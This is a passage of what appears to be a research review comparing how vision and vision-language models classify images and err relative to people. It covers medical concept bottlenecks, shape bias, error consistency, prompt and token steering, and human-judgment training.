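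*Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also tested Pang and colleagues' method on new skin images. The method scored 63.1%, compared with 62.4% for a plain bottleneck, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The paper's own model rounds every concept score to yes or no and learns rules that combine concepts with "and" and "or". It scored 73.5% on the new images and was about as accurate as the plain bottleneck on familiar ones.

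Gao and colleagues attribute the older models' losses to leakage, which rounding reduces. But rounding alone was not enough, since a yes-or-no bottleneck without the rules scored only 63.8%. Their model's lead over Pang and colleagues' method was smaller in F1, at 3.8 points, and F1 is the safer measure because the two classes are unequal in size. The model learned its rules from labeled images, so its advantage did not come from medical text.

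### New patients and hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten tasks in which a known shortcut reverses completely. Moving a model to another hospital brings less orderly changes, and they did not test KnoBo on a natural shift of this kind. When Choi and colleagues tested models on lymph node tissue from a new hospital, bottlenecks with concepts from text did no better than a linear probe.

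The problem remains serious even for models trained on medical images and text. *From Adults to Children* (2026) fitted linear probes to features from such models using X-rays of adults, then tested the probes on X-rays of children. BioViL-T's AUROC fell from 80.7% to 39.2%. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with a disease a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 50%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that networks trained on one public X-ray collection did consistently poorly on others.

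A recent bottleneck uses more detailed medical knowledge but has not faced such a test. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, had a radiologist specify which diseases can cause each of 11 findings. For concept k, their model computes:

P(c_k = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) Π (1 − η_jk)

The product runs over the patient's diseases, η_jk is the chance that disease j causes finding k, and λ_k is the chance that finding k appears for another reason. Suppose pneumonia causes cloudy areas in 60% of patients who have it, cancer causes them in 30% of patients who have it, and other causes produce them in 5% of all patients. A patient with both diseases then has a 73% chance of showing them. The model infers the most probable diseases from the findings.

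The model with the radiologist's links had an AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 76.3% for the same kind of model that learned all its links from data. Both used the same concept classifier, so the difference came from the links. But the training and test images came from the same collection, and the researchers extracted both findings and diagnoses from the same reports. The result shows that expert knowledge can improve a bottleneck on familiar data, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge protects against a shift in the data.

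### Words that expose a shortcut and help novices

An image model may diagnose disease using cues that no medical textbook mentions. Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, looked for such cues by describing a trained classifier in words. They fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors, then approximated its weights with a weighted sum of the vectors for 14 common adjectives. For melanoma, "coarse" counted toward a malignant lesion and "smooth" toward a benign one.

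When added, the word "marker" received about as much weight as the strongest words for malignancy. Doctors often mark suspicious lesions with ink. Among the images that best matched the word, 45% showed malignant lesions, compared with 32% of the rest. A list of concepts from medical literature would probably leave out ink marks, so using one could block this shortcut even if no one had identified it.

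Agarwal and colleagues also gave the words to people without medical training. Twelve participants classified 50 skin lesions as benign or malignant, then repeated the task with the three strongest adjectives for each class. Their average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%. Accuracy changed little within each session, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the gain, but the study had no control with random adjectives. On breast masses, 11 participants scored 48.4% without the words and 52.4% with them, both close to guessing.

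## Whether language makes models see and err like people, from 2018

Accuracy does not show whether a model uses the same cues or makes the same mistakes as people. Researchers measure this by giving people and models the same pictures and comparing their answers. The first large comparison included only models without language, so it is a useful baseline for judging what text adds.

In their 2018 texture-shape experiments, Geirhos and colleagues collected 48,560 answers from 97 people. On pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, people had a shape bias of about 96%, while four networks trained on ImageNet scored between 17% and 43%.

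The researchers then increased a network's shape bias without using text. They repainted every ImageNet photo in the style of a random painting, which mostly kept the object's outline but made its surface pattern useless for identifying it. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. A network can therefore learn from images alone to rely on shape, so a high shape bias in a model trained with text does not prove that the text caused it.

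The human figure may also exaggerate how strongly people prefer shape. Kim and colleagues had 88 people name either the shape or the texture in pictures of this kind. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People who can't identify a texture mostly have to go by the shape. In a new set of 6,000 pictures that show each cue separately, agreement was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

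### The errors of 52 models and 90 people

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared errors on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred or noisy photos. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. These are the results for some of the 52 models:

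| Model | Accuracy | Both right or both wrong | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 400 million images with text | 70.8% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M, 14 million labeled images | 67.2% | 73.3% | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 55.9% | 66.5% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student, 300 million images | 82.9% | 76.4% | 0.169 |

CLIP had the highest error consistency with people of all the models, but people still agreed with each other much more. Klein and colleagues put the gap between people and machines in this study at roughly 0.2. Ordinary networks scored about 0.2 with people, so two people would score about 0.4 with each other, and CLIP closed perhaps a third of the gap.

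It is unclear how much of this came from language. BiT-M learned from labels without captions and came close to CLIP with far fewer images. When the researchers relabeled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on them, the network became no more robust and no more consistent with people. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder also did poorly on most of the altered pictures, even though it had learned from text. The researchers concluded that the combination of training method and image encoder type mattered, because neither explained CLIP's results alone. They had no model trained on CLIP's 400 million images without the text, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of language.

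Noisy Student's low score is partly due to how error consistency is calculated. The model matched people's successes and failures on 76.4% of images, slightly more than CLIP did. But a model this accurate would match people on many images by chance, and error consistency subtracts those matches. Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right half the time, because error consistency can then be read as the share of copied answers even if the model's accuracy differs from people's.

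### Adding a language model to an image encoder

In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues repeated the texture-shape test with multimodal models, most of which pass the output of a CLIP-like image encoder to a language model. The models answered a multiple-choice question about each picture. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, except for GPT-4V, which scored 47.9%. All scored far above the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's 22% and far below people's 96%.

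The language model was not the main reason for the improvement over ResNet-50. A large CLIP, a common image encoder in these models, had a shape bias of about 60% on its own. Of 11 multimodal models compared with their own encoders, two had a significantly higher shape bias, two had a significantly lower one, and seven showed no significant change. The differences ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 7.4.

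Training an encoder with text did not guarantee a high shape bias either. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 20.8%, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50. Further training can also reduce shape bias. A large CLIP model's score fell from 59.8% to 32.1% after fine-tuning on ImageNet, although it still named either the shape or the texture about as often. Fitting CLIP's features to ImageNet's labels had also reduced its robustness.

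Prompts had a limited effect. Gavrikov and colleagues asked the models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture", and also had a language model search for more effective wording. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open model, was 68% with a neutral question and ranged from 49% to 72% with other prompts, a shift of up to about 19 points toward texture but only 4 toward shape. Even this range may overstate the effect of prompting, because the search used the test pictures. Many synonyms of "shape" and "texture" also shifted the answers, which is evidence that the meaning of the words mattered, not just one particular phrase.

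People are also hard to steer. Participants still chose the shape about 70% of the time when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it and click on the texture. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some participants may have been unable to identify the texture.

Text can also affect this preference during training. Networks that Gowda and colleagues trained with help from a language model chose the shape more often than an ordinary network did.

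### Seven kinds of conflict

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (November 2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues extended the comparison to seven other conflicts. Each test picture combines two or three objects. For example, a picture may show one object on the left and another on the right, show an object with the name of another written across it, or combine the coarse, blurry structure of one picture with the fine detail of a second. The researchers collected ten human answers per picture from 54,122 people and tested recent open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families.

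The models did not share a pattern of preferences. People chose the coarse structure in 79.5% of cases, and no model did so in more than 61.0%. But people see coarse structure more easily in a small or distant picture, so the 79.5% figure may depend on the participants' screens. Models also favored objects in the foreground, but less strongly than people did.

The researchers then tried to make four models follow a chosen cue. They used an automatic search for the best prompt, and for two of the models they also trained *steering tokens*, which are lists of numbers added to the image before the model processes it. The results for Qwen3.5-9B show how often it chose each cue:

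| Cue | People, neutral question | Model, neutral question | Model, best prompt | Model, steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left object | 51.2% | 53.3% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Written word | 32.5% | 12.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Background object | 40.5% | 47.1% | 63.2% | 97.3% |
| Coarse structure | 79.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 99.3% |
| Fine detail | 20.5% | 44.2% | 58.2% | 87.4% |

A prompt could make the model choose the left object or the written word almost every time, but prompts were much less effective at steering it toward the background or toward coarse or fine structure. To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each cue from the models' internal layers. Accuracy reached 99% for left and right objects but never exceeded 72% for coarse and fine structure, and a prompt cannot make the language model use visual information that doesn't reach it in a usable form.

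Examples worked even less well than instructions. The researchers showed the models five pictures with answers that followed one cue, such as the written word. When asked to explain the pattern, the models named the written word in 74% to 100% of cases, but they then chose it in only 3% to 35% of their answers. The models often failed to apply a rule they had stated correctly, which is also a reason to distrust a model's own account of the features it used.

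Steering tokens change how the image encoder itself processes the picture. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the tokens, to minimize:

−log p_t − λ log Σ p_c

Here p_t is the probability the model gives the object shown by the target cue, the sum covers all objects in the picture, and λ is usually 5. Suppose the coarse structure shows a dog, the fine detail shows a car, and the target is the dog. If the model gives the dog 0.6, the car 0.3 and absent objects 0.1, the first term is 0.51 and the second is 0.53. Moving the car's probability to the dog lowers the first term to 0.11, but the second term falls only if the model gives absent objects less probability.

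The tokens are learned from thousands of pictures with known answers and can't be read as words, so their success shows what further training can do where language fails. They also don't make the model more like people. Tokens for coarse structure moved Qwen3.5-9B from below the human preference for it to far above, because the training goal was for the model to follow that one cue every time.

### When words and images disagree

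A multimodal model also has to decide how far to trust text when it conflicts with the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) uses a standard from research on human perception, the *ideal observer*, which gives more weight to the more reliable source. If the errors of both sources follow a bell curve, the ideal weight on the image is:

w = (1/σ_I²) / (1/σ_I² + 1/σ_T²)

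σ_I and σ_T are the typical sizes of the errors from the image and the text. If a model's length estimates are typically off by 2 centimeters from the image and 1 centimeter from the text, the image should get a weight of 0.2.

For two of the six models with reported results, the weights changed with reliability almost exactly as they should. The other four adjusted by only 23% to 64% of the ideal amount. The models' average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, so some barely used the picture. But when the picture showed an object in an unusual color, the models reported that color 64% to 79% of the time. So whether language overrides vision depends on the task, and a class description could have too much influence in one case and too little in another.

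### Learning from human judgments

People can also teach a model which things are similar without describing them. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind method based on *odd-one-out* judgments, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that does not belong. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models picked the cat because they relied more on features such as texture and background color.

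Millions of human judgments were available, but they covered only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a large model directly. The DeepMind team worked around this in three steps:

1. They trained a small add-on for SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, to predict the human choices. They kept SigLIP itself unchanged so that it would not lose what it had learned.
2. This teacher model made millions of odd-one-out choices on a million other images. The team called the resulting dataset AligNet.
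3. Other vision models learned from AligNet.

The retrained models agreed with people substantially more often, including on a new set of human judgments. They were also better at learning a class from a single image and more accurate under distribution shift. Lampinen and Greff show these gains in bar charts without exact figures. The retraining improved both human-likeness and OOD accuracy without using class descriptions, although SigLIP had originally learned from images with text.

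AligNet resembles Gowda and colleagues' explicit guidance, which also trains a network to reproduce similarities. In explicit guidance the similarities came from descriptions, and on CelebA most of the gain remained when the descriptions were wrong. It is likewise unclear how much of AligNet's gain comes from the human judgments. Comparing its students with students of an unmodified SigLIP would separate the effect of those judgments from the effect of learning from a strong teacher.

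A study in a much simpler setting gives some evidence that descriptions can pass on human assumptions. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases in Machines* (2022), Kumar, Correa and colleagues trained agents to uncover hidden patterns on small grids. As a side task, the agents had to predict a numerical representation of a description of the pattern, much as Mu and colleagues' image network had to produce features from which a caption could be generated. Agents trained with descriptions written by people behaved more like people than those trained with synthetic descriptions did.

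This control is informative because both groups received text, but the synthetic descriptions were less abstract than those written by people, who tend to summarize a pattern with a concept that covers many squares at once. Computer programs that included reusable concepts had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from abstraction rather than from English itself. The experiment also avoided the hardest part of image classification, because a square on a grid is easy to recognize, which may not be true of a beak in a photo.

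### Charts, spatial inconsistencies and scenes

Multimodal models have improved quickly, so even comparisons from 2025 and 2026 may not hold for the newest models. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared which questions about charts people and models got wrong. On all six tests, the models' error patterns matched people's much less closely than those of different groups of people matched each other. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people found the spatial inconsistency in 79% to 87% of cases, depending on the number of options, while GPT-5 found it in at most 38%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

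*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covers ten years of models that describe scenes. Multimodal language models made fewer errors of every kind than the older systems. The only significant kind left was relying on different parts of the image than people do, which is easy to miss when the description is correct.

### Whether robustness and human-likeness rise together

Similarity to people and robustness sometimes improve together, as with AligNet, but either can improve without the other. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photos had a shape bias close to people's in many categories, but its overall error score on 15 kinds of image damage was 77.3, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network (lower is better). It did better than the ordinary network with noise and worse with blur. Training on repainted and ordinary photos together lowered the score to 69.3, so the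 variety of the images may have mattered more than shape bias.

In an even clearer case from the 2021 comparison, five versions of ResNet-50 differed in how strongly their training protected them against tiny, deliberately harmful changes to an image. From the weakest protection to the strongest, the networks became more like people in two respects, with error consistency with people rising from 0.178 to 0.240 and shape bias also increasing. But they became less robust overall, with accuracy on the altered pictures falling from 54.5% to 50.1%.

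The relationship also depends on whether people or models are better at the task. On five of the 17 picture sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12, the models were more accurate than people, and the more robust models did not make more human-like errors. This is partly arithmetic, because unequal accuracy limits error consistency. The limit disappears when a model matches human accuracy and returns when the model exceeds it. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, few of the models that beat people matched human error consistency, which fits this pattern.

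In a newer example, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object over the word written across it in 29.4% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version and 67.5% for people. As the models got larger, they first became more like people and then chose the object more often than people did. The largest model is better for a user who wants to know what is in the picture, even though its behavior is less human.

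People also use backgrounds as context, so a model that ignored them completely would not see as people do. Such a model might still do better on Waterbirds than a person who gets only a brief look. A class description can list webbed feet as a feature of waterbirds, but it does not specify how much weight to give a lake when the feet are hidden, which people have learned from experience. None of these studies measured whether giving a model class descriptions makes its errors on such pictures more like people's.
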